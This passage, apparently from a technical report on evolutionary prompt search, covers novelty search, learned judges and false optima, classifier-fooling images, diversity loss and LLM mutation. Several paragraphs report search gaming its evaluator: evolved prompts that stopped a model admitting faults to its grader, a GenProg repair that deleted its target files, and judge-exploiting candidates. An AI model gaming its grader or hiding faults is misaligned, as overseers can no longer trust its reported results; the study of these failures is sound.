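2. The algorithm measures the distance from each new behaviour to its k nearest neighbours, among both the current population and an archive of past discoveries.
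3. The average of those distances is the candidate's novelty, and the most novel candidates become parents.
4. Sufficiently novel candidates join the archive, so repeating them later earns less.

If k is 3 and a robot stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is 2. If another robot stops in an unexplored corridor 10, 12 and 14 metres from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is 12, even if the corridor leads away from the exit.

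Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary evolution, which rewarded robots for finishing close to a maze's exit. Dead ends near the exit could trap ordinary evolution, because a robot had to move away from the exit to get round the wall. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and ordinary evolution in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better there than giving no guidance. Both methods always succeeded in the easier maze, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials and ordinary evolution 56,334.

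Novelty search still depends on how the designer chooses to describe behaviour. If behaviour in a maze is described by the final position, the search will probably reach the exit, because the maze has a limited number of places to stop and the exit is one of them. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that in a large space of behaviours, novelty search can lose focus and spend most of its effort on regions that never lead to a good solution. The paper therefore discusses methods that combine novelty with ordinary fitness.

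### How far the Picbreeder result generalises

The table makes the comparison between people and the program look more equal than it is. Nobody on Picbreeder set out to breed the Skull, and thousands of other pictures would have counted as successes. The program had to find one picture, which the researchers chose after users had bred it. Woolley and Stanley accept that the site's algorithm found the Skull only once, but reply that the real achievement is how consistently it produced interesting pictures. They also note that users who arrived with a specific picture in mind often found the site frustrating, and that re-evolving the Skull by hand would be virtually impossible. The result is therefore evidence of how a fixed target hinders the search, and doesn't show that people are better than programs at reaching one.

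Later work has weakened the claim that the target itself was the problem. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the task of matching pictures that users had bred. A search that kept a large set of good but different candidates far outperformed one that kept only the closest matches. A search can therefore progress toward a fixed target if it keeps candidates that don't yet resemble the target.

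The score and the search method matter as well. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney used a score based on a trained vision network, which matches human perception better than comparing images pixel by pixel. With pixel comparison, the original algorithm produced simple, blurry pictures. With the new score, it usually found the right general shape, contrary to what Woolley and Stanley's argument about better measures would suggest. Fine-tuning each network with gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps, raised average similarity from 0.44 to 0.62. Adding inputs that help the networks draw fine detail raised it to 0.71. These are closer matches, but they don't show that the method would pass Woolley and Stanley's threshold.

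Gradient descent can even reproduce the Skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output the same picture, then compared its internal parts with those of the Picbreeder original. The original had meaningful components, which were split and tangled in the trained network, so changing individual weights in the original was much more likely to produce a sensible variation of the skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models have the same defect, but their direct evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture.

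The choice of baselines also limits the broader case for searching without a goal. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) observes that most studies compare such methods with single-objective search, and few compare them with multi-objective search. Part of the advantage might come from not relying on a single score, which multi-objective search could also provide.

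Judging candidates by how closely they resemble a finished product can be a poor way to find the steps that produce it, particularly when the search keeps only the closest matches.

### When people rate prompts

Takagi's cases and Picbreeder concern pictures, sounds and designs, and Quiroz and colleagues used simulated users. None of this work tests people rating or selecting evolved prompts. The closest case in Takagi's survey is Free Knowledge Exchange, a web forum where participants themselves created the variations by combining and rewriting one another's written answers, and an answer's fitness was the level of interest in it. Takagi describes how the forum worked but doesn't report how well.

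Fatigue should also be a problem when people rate prompts, and may be worse. A person can take in 15 small pictures almost at once, but has to read texts one at a time, just as they have to listen to sounds one at a time. The rater also needs to judge the answers a prompt produces, because its wording can be a poor guide to how well it works. Few people would have picked "SOLUTION" as a good prompt for maths problems before seeing its score. If each of 15 prompts produces five answers, a run of 20 generations requires reading 1,500 answers, which takes more than 12 hours at 30 seconds each.

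Short scales and pairwise choices should help here too, because they spare the user from making fine distinctions, which are difficult whatever the material. In Takagi's survey, users adjusting speech-processing systems did best when every candidate in a generation processed the same recording and the recording changed between generations, which made comparison easier and reduced boredom. The equivalent for prompts would be to test every prompt in a generation on the same questions, then change the questions for the next generation.

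Estimating ratings from similarity is riskier. Quiroz and colleagues could measure similarity by counting the positions where two candidates differed, because each position had the same small effect on the true score. Prompts don't work this way, as GPT-5 Mini showed when irrelevant trivia lowered its maths score, so two prompts can share nearly all their words and deserve very different ratings.

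How precise the rater's judgement must be depends on the task. If someone wants a friendlier writing style, many prompts may be equally good, so the rater doesn't have to find a single best one. But if the prompts are maths problems for training a solver, a reference answer can be wrong without the rater noticing, and consistent ratings won't reveal the error.

It is least clear whether deception carries over. Prompt developers usually have a goal, and a prompt that performs poorly now could be a stepping stone to a much better one. But a language model can rewrite a whole prompt at once, so it may skip intermediate steps that small random mutations would have to pass through. A direct test could follow Woolley and Stanley's design. People would breed prompts by choosing whatever seemed interesting, and an automated search would then try to reproduce the behaviour of the best ones, starting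 from the same prompts and using the same rewriting model.

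## What goes wrong when a learned judge replaces the person?

A person who rates candidates gets tired after 10 or 20 generations, so researchers have long tried to fit a model to the ratings and let the search continue without the person. They also fit models to replace slow simulations and experiments. Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* mentions three-dimensional airflow simulations that needed more than ten hours for each design. A learned judge scores candidates almost at once, but it only approximates the evaluator it replaces, and evolutionary search tends to find the candidates for which the approximation is worst.

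### How selection finds the judge's errors

A learned judge's score for a candidate equals the candidate's true quality plus an error. The error tends to be small for candidates that resemble the judge's training data and larger for unfamiliar ones.

Suppose 100 candidates resemble the judge's training data and should each score 6, while another 100 are unfamiliar and should each score 3. The judge's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.2 in the familiar group and 2 in the unfamiliar one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The top familiar candidate therefore scores about 6.5 and the top unfamiliar one about 8, so the search picks the unfamiliar candidate as a parent even though it is half as good.

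When a learned judge overrates a prompt, the prompt's offspring usually share the overrated features, and some differ from the judge's training data even more than their parent did. If that increases the overestimate, those offspring outscore the parent, and the population moves further from the prompts that the judge can score accurately. Rescoring them doesn't help, because a model with fixed weights normally repeats its error.

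Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, illustrate this with green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They trained a model to predict fitness from variants close to the natural protein, then kept it fixed while it guided a search over more distant ones. As the selected variants moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9, so the search looked successful from the predictions alone. This example covers one protein and one model, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

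The GenProg program that deleted its target files exploited a fault that a programmer could remove. The protein model's errors can't be removed that way, because the model fitted its training data and had no information about the distant variants. Correcting it requires measuring those variants, which a search that relies on a fixed model never does.

### False optima

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem made an early attempt to use learned judges in interactive evolution in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images* (1994). They trained neural networks of five designs on a user's preferences so that the networks could evolve attractive images similar to those the user had bred in interactive sessions. They report both successes and shortcomings for the designs.

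Jin's survey gives the main danger a name. A false optimum is a candidate that is best according to the approximate model but not according to the original fitness function. A quadratic curve, one of the models in the survey, shows how this can happen. Suppose a person rates prompts out of 10 and gives 2 to a prompt with no worked examples, 3 to one with a single example, and 5 to one with two. The quadratic curve through these points is

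2 + n/2 + n²/2,

where n is the number of examples. It gives a prompt with ten examples a score of 57. If the person's ratings actually level off at 6, a search guided by the curve will keep adding examples for no benefit.

More data would correct this curve, but the amount needed grows quickly with the number of settings. A quadratic model of k settings has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, and fitting them requires at least that many true evaluations, which is 66 for ten settings and 5,151 for 100. If each evaluation were a ten-hour airflow simulation, running 5,151 of them one after another would take nearly six years.

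Jin writes in a survey that a search using only an approximate model is very likely to converge on a false optimum. The survey reports that researchers nonetheless very often assumed their models were accurate and never used the original fitness function during the search. Two of the three examples it cites are models of human evaluators.

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found on two benchmark problems that the search converged incorrectly when the learned model had false optima. Their remedy, evolution control, keeps using the original fitness function for part of the search. It can score some of the candidates in every generation, or every candidate in some generations.

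A search guided by a learned model can still need many true evaluations. *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin and Rasheed, 2005) summarises an experiment on the Ackley function, a mathematical test landscape with many small peaks and dips. Each generation had 12 offspring, and the search converged correctly only if the original function scored about half of them. Choosing the offspring the model rated highest for this scoring worked better than choosing at random. This makes sense because an overestimate does the most damage when the rating is high.

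Jin and Sendhoff (2002), in *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent application, propose adjusting the number of checks during the search:

1. The population evolves for a few generations with the model supplying the scores.
2. The original function then scores a generation.
3. The program compares the two evaluators' scores to estimate the model's error near the current population, and retrains the model on the new results.
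4. If the error is large, the next check comes sooner.

A learned judge's error near the current population matters more than its average error over all possible candidates, because the next parents will come from that population. Jin and Sendhoff contrast their method with an earlier one that checked only the fittest candidate, once every 50 generations, and went wrong when the fitness landscape was complex.

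The application's claim that the method can "guarantee the correct convergence" of the search is too strong. Three years later, Jin and Rasheed still listed a theoretical analysis of evolution under approximate models as missing. The evidence therefore comes from test problems, and the figure of one half applies to only one of them.

### Images that fool a classifier

Artists have used the same weakness deliberately. Machado, Romero and Manaris (2014), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, trained a neural network to tell famous paintings from images made by their evolutionary program, as part of what they call an arms race between the network and the program. *Feature selection and novelty in computational aesthetics*, by Correia, Machado and colleagues, describes how evolution exploits the classifier's shortcomings to make images that it misclassifies. These images are added to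 the training set and the classifier is retrained, so evolution has to produce something different. A later version of this loop, in *Breaking the Mould* (Correia and Machado, 2020), kept producing novel images over several rounds.

This is a success for an artist who wants a changing style, but it would be less encouraging for someone who wanted retraining to produce a reliable judge, since the novel images in each round could result from new mistakes by the classifier.

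In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested whether retraining removes such mistakes. They evolved images against two classifiers, one that recognised handwritten digits and one that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. An image's fitness for a category was the classifier's confidence that the image belonged to it, and the algorithm kept the best image so far for each category.

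Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures but got images that looked like static or abstract patterns, many of which the classifiers labelled with over 99% confidence. For digits, this took fewer than 50 generations. The drawing method doesn't explain the failure. One version of the experiment used the same kind of drawing network as Picbreeder, whose users had bred recognisable pictures with it. The ImageNet classifier often labelled those pictures much as their breeders had.

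Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns which features separate its categories, not everything a member of a category should have. Red stitching on a white background separates baseballs from the other 999 categories, so an evolved image could get a high score for the stitching without containing a ball. Many images repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur might discount such images, but the models of that kind available in 2014 couldn't handle ImageNet.

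Retraining gave opposite results for the two classifiers. For the digit classifier, the researchers added the fooling images to the training data as an eleventh category, trained a new network, and evolved new images against it, repeating this for 15 rounds. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, but evolution could still produce unrecognisable images that the latest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

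With ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence in the evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the evolved images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the new category, although it had never seen pictures like them. It had apparently learned to recognise the drawing method, not just meaningless pictures. It is therefore hard to fool with this method, but as a judge it would also reject many good pictures. A judge of prompts retrained in this way might likewise learn to penalise the rewriting model's style.

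Combining judges did not solve the problem. When fitness was the average confidence of three differently designed networks, evolution still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. A second network may be more useful outside the search, where its label or confidence can help identify many of the images that fooled the first. When the researchers showed images evolved against one ImageNet network to another with the same design but different starting weights, both networks gave the same label to 64% of them, but only 6% of the images got over 99% confidence for that label from both.

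### Garbled prompts that work

A winning prompt can look strange without being an exploit. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, improved prompts by deleting words and parts of words. One common prompt asks a model to work a problem out step by step to be sure of the right answer. With it, InstructGPT solved 81.5% of the problems in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. A simple search that tried one deletion after another shortened the prompt to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which raised the score to 86.7%.

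The same researchers then built an evolutionary version, PromptQuine, in which each mutation deletes between one and four tokens. They started with prompts that contained one worked example and tested the results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on six classification tasks. These are the average accuracies:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One worked example, unchanged | 69.6 |
| EvoPrompt | 73.6 |
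| Promptbreeder | 75.8 |
| One worked example, pruned by PromptQuine | 77.5 |
| Four worked examples, unchanged | 72.0 |
| Four worked examples, pruned by PromptQuine | 81.3 |

The final accuracy comes from comparing the model's answers with known labels on test questions that the search didn't use. Nguyen's images were failures because nobody could recognise them. The garbled prompts are odd, but they get correct answers, as their designers wanted, so they aren't examples of specification gaming. They aren't random either, since many kept the words that name the answer categories, and removing those words lowered accuracy slightly on average.

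Pruned prompts can be sensitive to small changes in the starting template. On one task, where the model decides how two sentences are logically related, accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% across templates that differed only in things like separators, spacing and minor wording.

Most prompt populations don't look like this, because a language model rewrites the prompts and nearly always returns readable sentences. A judge's errors can still shape such a population. If a judge overrates confident answers, for example, selection will favour a prompt that says "Answer with authority and avoid unnecessary qualifications". That looks like sensible advice, so a reader is less likely to suspect a problem than if they saw static or broken grammar.

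Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that more orderly variation can make a learned judge easier to exploit. When they randomly mutated images pixel by pixel, the ImageNet classifier's median confidence reached only 21.6% after 20,000 generations. With the drawing networks, which produce regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, it reached 88.1% after 5,000. A fluent rewriter may similarly find high-scoring candidates faster than random edits would, including ones that the judge overrates.

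Fluency could also help. Readable prompts are probably closer to the judge's training data than random strings, so the judge may make smaller errors on them. An experiment could compare the effects by evolving one set of prompts with random edits and another with a language model, using the same judge for both, then scoring the winners from each set by hand or with an answer key.

### A model and nine people breed robots

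A judge can disagree with people about individual candidates and still lead evolution to similar results. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) bred simulated soft robots for movement that fitted a word such as "adorably" or "weirdly". The judge was the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images. It received four snapshots of each of two robots, described how their shapes changed, defined the word, and chose one robot. To guard against a preference for the top or bottom of the picture, the researchers repeated each comparison with the positions swapped and accepted a choice only if the model picked the same robot both times.

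Nine students then bred robots for three of the words. Each student handled one trial of 20 generations, with 30 choices in each generation, and started from the same population and the same pairs as the model. The table shows how often the student and the model made the same choice in the first generation:

| Word | Student 1 (%) | Student 2 (%) | Student 3 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
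| Adorably | 43.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Weirdly | 76.7 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 62.2 |
| Solemnly | 50.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 55.6 |

Each row has different students. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree half the time on average, and with 90 pairs per word, they would usually agree on between about 40% and 60%. Only the average for "weirdly" is outside that range, and one of its three students agreed with the model less than half the time. Miyazaki and colleagues didn't measure how often two people agree with each other, so the rates may be low as much because the words are vague as because of any fault in the model.

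The final robots nevertheless had a lot in common. For "weirdly", both kinds of selection favoured bodies that opened or spread widely. For "solemnly", both led to nearly square bodies that moved little, though the model often chose hollow squares while people preferred dense ones. For "adorably", both produced some robots with legs, but the students' robots looked more clearly like animals or faces.

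The similarity may arise because selection accumulates the effects of small preferences that the person and the model share. If both slightly prefer robots that move a lot, that preference can shape the population over 20 generations, while random disagreements have less effect. A preference that only the model has would build up in the same way, and the hollow squares may be an example.

The study can't establish how similar the results are. It has three trials per word, and the comparison of the final robots is mostly the researchers' interpretation. They also mapped the robots by similarity, but the map used written descriptions from Gemma 3, so it could miss differences that the judge doesn't detect. The agreement rates come from random starting populations, before selection could push the robots toward the judge's errors. A better test would be to have other people compare the final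 robots from both groups without knowing who had bred them.

### Language models as judges of text

Miyazaki and colleagues also had the model compare its own first and last generations, and it usually chose the last. This shows selection was consistent, but any judge with stable preferences would produce the same result. Evolution guided by language-model judges has the same problem.

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to make such judges more reliable by giving them smaller decisions. Their system, MADE, splits a request into specific requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met and explains what is missing. A candidate's fitness is the fraction of requirements met. The better half of the population become parents, and a second model revises them using the judge's explanations.

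The average score on BigGen, which tests abilities such as planning and reasoning, rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 after three rounds with a population of four. The judge also supplied these scores, so the rise could reflect better answers, answers that suit the judge's biases, or both.

The results on DevAI, a set of 55 software projects, were more mixed. The share of requirements met rose from 48.5% in the starting population to 61.9%, counting a requirement only if the ones it depended on were also met. The share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. This drop, from two projects to one, is too small to count as evidence of harm, but the two results show that the share of requirements met can rise considerably without any more projects being finished.

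Zhao and colleagues also tested the judge's consistency and found that its repeated scores for the same charts agreed closely, even when they added noise to the images or made the model's output more random. But a judge with a fixed bias would also score consistently, so this test would not detect one.

Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, but that bias probably doesn't explain MADE's results. On the hard part of InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, MADE raised the share of answers that satisfied every constraint from 72% to 95%, while the average length fell slightly, from 2,025 characters to 1,987.

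Biddulph and Carroll's word game is more direct evidence that evolved text can exploit a judge, because evolution found prompts that discouraged the model from admitting faults to its grader. But Biddulph and Carroll had built this weakness into the task and asked for exploits in most runs, so the experiment doesn't show how often exploits would appear in an ordinary search.

### Letting only real evaluations admit a candidate

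MADE has no better evaluator to check its judge against during the search. Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues built after their protein example, is for tasks where a better evaluator exists but is expensive. It searches for programs, such as one that controls how a battery charges, and evolves its own judges at the same time. A language model writes each judge as a short program using its knowledge of the task, and Janus fits the adjustable numbers in that program to past real results. The main part of the search works like this:

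1. The language model writes new candidates, using parents that have already passed a real evaluation.
2. Several judges score each candidate, which then waits in a pool.
3. Janus chooses a candidate from the pool and runs the real evaluator on it.
4. Janus discards the judges' predictions. The candidate can join the population only if the real evaluator finds it valid, and its fitness is the real score.
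5. The result changes how much weight each judge gets for similar candidates, and becomes data for refitting the judges later.

An overestimate therefore wastes one real evaluation instead of giving a poor candidate many descendants.

To choose from the pool, Janus gives each candidate a priority of

a·p·s + b·p·u + c·n,

where s is its predicted quality, p is the predicted chance that it is valid, u is the judges' uncertainty, n is its novelty, and a, b and c are weights. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and two candidates both have a 0.9 chance of being valid. The first has a predicted quality of 0.8, uncertainty of 0.1 and novelty of 0.1, which gives a priority of 0.785. The second has a lower predicted quality of 0.6, but its uncertainty of 0.5 and novelty of 0.3 raise its priority to 0.825. Janus tests the second one, and the result should improve the judges where they know least.

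The judges could also all underrate a good candidate, which would then never reach the real evaluator. To guard against this, Janus regularly sends some new candidates to the real evaluator without ranking them.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar program search that had no learned judges. They counted how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without judges eventually achieved, averaging over three runs:

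| Task | Without judges | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a battery quickly | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Control network congestion | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Send two wavelengths of light to different outputs | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Control a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restock perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The reduction averaged 59.1% but varied widely, and Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens for each real evaluation. The extra tokens are worthwhile when an evaluation takes hours rather than a second. On the two tasks where Liu and colleagues tested judges that didn't evolve, the final improvement was 13% and 34% smaller than with evolving judges.

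The rule is only as reliable as the real evaluator. In these experiments the real evaluators were simulators, and the battery score depended on a formula that predicts a battery's lifespan from its early wear. Janus keeps its judges' errors out of the population, but it can't prevent a search from exploiting an error in the simulator or the formula.

For prompts, the equivalent rule would be to let a language-model judge choose which prompts to test, but to admit a prompt only after the replies it produces have been scored by a person or against an answer key. Janus's tasks didn't include prompts or human ratings, so the saving for prompts could be quite different from 59%.

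## Why do populations lose diversity?

Populations lose diversity because selection copies the top scorers, because chance eliminates some candidates regardless of score, and because the step that creates new candidates may keep producing the same kinds. The last cause matters much more when a language model rewrites the prompts. Losing diversity limits the search, which can only choose among the candidates it has. If 100 prompts become 100 versions of one prompt, crossover has nothing different to combine. If that prompt also scores well only because the evaluator made a mistake, the population no longer contains a sound alternative.

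### How quickly one prompt takes over

Takeover time is the number of generations the best candidate needs to fill a population with its copies when selection acts alone. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* estimates it for several kinds of selection. In a tournament, a lesser candidate wins a place in the next generation only if all s candidates drawn are lesser. So if Q is the share of the population that isn't a copy of the best candidate, that share is Q^s one generation later.

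Suppose a population has 100 prompts, one of which has the highest score, and tournaments are between two. Q starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.99², or 0.98, after one generation. These are the expected numbers of copies of the best prompt:

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 4 | 15 | 47 | 92 | 99 |

For a population of N, the takeover time is approximately

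(ln N + ln ln N) / ln s.

With a population of N = 100 and tournaments of size s = 2, selection alone fills the population with copies of the best candidate in (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about nine, generations. Tournaments of four halve that time. Doubling the population to 200 adds only about one generation, so a larger population does little to preserve diversity.

Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores, so a poor prompt that a bug ranks first can take over in nine generations, however large the error. With roulette-wheel selection, the speed of takeover depends on the size of the error. If all the prompts would otherwise score equally and a bug multiplies one prompt's score by r, the ratio of its copies to all the others grows r-fold each generation. A prompt with a doubled score takes over in about 13 generations, and one with a tenfold score in about four.

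These estimates are averages, and a lone prompt can disappear early because the 200 random draws in the first generation miss it about 13% of the time. They also leave out mutation and crossover. In a real search, a family of related prompts takes over, and this happens more slowly if rewriting often removes whatever earned the score. Goldberg and Deb treat takeover time as a guide to how long a search can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring.

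*On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) explains that weaker selection lets worse candidates survive longer. Some of them may lead to something better, but good candidates also take over the population more slowly.

Prompt populations can narrow this way too. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes a search that evolves 48 prompts over 100 generations to reveal what an add-on to an image generator was secretly trained to draw. According to the paper, selecting for the score alone can produce many minor variations of one high-scoring prompt. The search therefore groups prompts by how much text they share, occasionally adds random new ones, and does a larger restart if the best prompt stays the same for three generations.

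### Variety lost by chance

Genetic drift is change in a population through chance alone. Suppose 100 prompts all have the same score, and the algorithm fills the next generation with 100 random draws, returning each prompt to the pool after drawing it. The chance that a given prompt is never drawn is (99/100)^100, or about 37%, so roughly 37 prompts are lost. Without mutation they can't come back, so variety can only fall, and eventually every prompt is a copy of the same one.

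*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measured how long populations of random strings of ones and zeros take to become uniform when every string has the same fitness. With roulette-wheel selection, a population of 100 took 205 generations on average, one of 200 took 394, and one of 400 took 818. The time is roughly proportional to the population's size, so a population of ten prompts might become uniform in about 20 generations.

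Drift is much slower than takeover in a population of 100, but the gap is smaller for the small populations common in prompt evolution. Ties also make drift more important. A prompt scored on 20 problems can get only 21 different scores, and selection can't distinguish between prompts with the same score.

Drift is partly avoidable. Gulayeva and colleagues also tested stochastic universal selection, which spaces its choices evenly instead of drawing each one independently. When all scores are equal, it copies every candidate exactly once. None of those populations had become uniform after 100,000 generations.

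Random drift has no preferred direction, so it should lead separate runs to different results. If many runs without selection change in the same way, the likely cause is the process that writes new candidates.

### A language model that keeps returning to the same forms

Random mutation usually counteracts both takeover and drift by adding candidates that the population doesn't contain. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested whether language-model mutation does the same, removing selection so that any loss of variety had to come from the mutations.

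The candidates were small programs for moving an agent around a grid. At each step, a language model received the current program and a list of permitted commands, and returned one altered version. Any valid new program became the next parent, regardless of what it did. Each chain continued for 300 accepted mutations.

Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct program structures. To find a program's structure, they replaced its actions, directions and conditions with placeholders. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard to the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right".

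The main experiment ran 150 chains of mutations with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the mutation instruction and three starting programs for each. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 different structures, which means that over 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure already seen. Most chains found little new after the first 50 to 100 steps, and some ended up alternating between two programs.

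For comparison, the researchers ran chains with the random branch mutation of classical genetic programming. These averaged about 270 different programs and 143 structures, so the programming language allowed plenty of variety.

The wording of the instruction had a large effect. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 more chains for each of four wordings, with these averages:

| Instruction | Different programs | Different structures |
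|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

Asking for exploratory changes worked about as well as random mutation, so convergence isn't inevitable even with this model. The instructions also call for changes of different sizes. Swapping left for right is enough to satisfy a request for "a small mutation", but the classical method could replace most of a program at once. It would be fairer to compare the more cautious wordings with a random method limited to equally small edits.

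The choice of model also affected diversity. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the least variety, with six programs that all had the same structure, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced the most, with 301 programs and 225 structures. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. But each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so the ranking of models is less certain than the effect of wording.

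Instructions with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results, so a developer can't reliably choose a good one by reading it. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running chains without selection before starting a search, to find a wording that keeps producing new structures. They note that selection might push a population out of these repetitive patterns, but their experiment couldn't test this. The experiment also didn't measure what the programs did, and programs with the same structure can behave differently.

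### The closest test on text

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on prompts. The nearest equivalent uses ordinary text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase human-written sentences, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, although they had expected the wording to wander.

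They scored this resemblance from 0 to 1, where 1 means every version was identical to the one two rounds before. For English sentences, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. For paragraphs, polishing scored 0.86 and clarifying 0.83. These two tasks are closer to prompt evolution, where a model is often asked to improve an existing text. Neither choosing at random among four instructions nor alternating among four models broke the cycle.

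A prompt population may become less repetitive than a chain of paraphrases, because a paraphrase has to keep the original's meaning while a new prompt can contain a different idea. The paraphrasing experiment also continued each time with the most probable of ten paraphrases, which favours familiar wording. And methods such as GEPA give the rewriting model new feedback in each round. The paraphrasing result is therefore a good reason to test whether prompt mutation loses variety, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

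### Questions that differ only in wording

For training problems, variety of wording matters less than variety of skills. Suppose a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs, and a car park has motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles with 94 wheels. Both questions lead to the equations

x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94,

so there are 12 rabbits, or 12 cars. A solver that can answer one has little to learn from the other, yet the two have few words in common.

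R-Zero penalises its question generator for similar wording within a batch. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training while the questions became more alike in the skills they required. To measure those skills, their method, R-Diverse, compares solutions:

1. A coding model translates the question into a short Python function that would solve it. The function uses neutral names such as x and y, and keeps the question's numbers separate from the procedure.
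2. A second model converts the function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code.
3. The program compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two point in the same direction.

R-Diverse also stores questions from earlier rounds and gives new questions an extra penalty for resembling them. The penalty is half the amount by which a question's similarity to its closest stored match exceeds 0.5, plus half the amount by which its average similarity to all stored questions exceeds 0.25. A question with a closest-match similarity of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 would have a penalty of 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The solver also retrains on some of the stored questions so that it doesn't forget them.

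GPT-4o checked whether new questions duplicated earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, while under R-Diverse it fell from 59% to 53%. GPT-4o was instructed to count any two questions that used the same technique as duplicates, and to favor that label when in doubt, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the individual rates.

The solver benefited too. These are average scores on seven maths tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, which started at 42.6:

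| | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 50.7 | 52.6 |

R-Diverse avoided the collapse, and its final score was 3.5 points above R-Zero's best. It is less clear which part of the method was responsible. Removing both the penalty for resembling earlier questions and the repeated practice lowered the final score to 49.6, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it to 50.5. But the full method's score on one of the seven tests, AIME 2025, swung from 2.2% to 16.0% between rounds. That swing moves the average by two points, about as much as the comparison of skills appears to add.

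Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, tested a diversity reward more directly. A single model both writes and solves maths problems, beginning with "What is 1+1?". The reward for a new problem includes its distance from the most similar problem so far, much as in novelty search. The distance comes from embeddings of the problems themselves, without translation into code. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with and without this part of the reward:

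| | Maths average | General reasoning average | Different concepts in the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.58 | 14.31 | – |
| Without the diversity reward | 26.84 | 14.52 | 3,328 |
| With the diversity reward | 29.57 | 17.02 | 5,914 |

About two-thirds of the improvement in maths and nearly all of that in general reasoning depended on the diversity reward. Performance still levelled off after extended training. Kwan and colleagues suggest that staying novel within one subject may require stronger exploration.

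Although these methods train generators, a prompt population selected only for difficulty could likewise fill up with rewordings of one difficult skill.

### Sharing fitness and separating populations

Fitness sharing makes similar candidates split their reward. It divides each candidate's score by a crowding count, which adds up

1 − d/σ

for every candidate closer than a chosen radius σ, where d is the distance to that candidate. A candidate counts itself as 1. Suppose three prompts are almost identical and score 18 each, while a very different one scores 12. The first three have a crowding count of about 3, so their shared fitness is 6. The different prompt keeps its 12 and is now the most likely parent. If the two kinds are far enough apart, they are in balance when the population contains three of the first for every two of the second.

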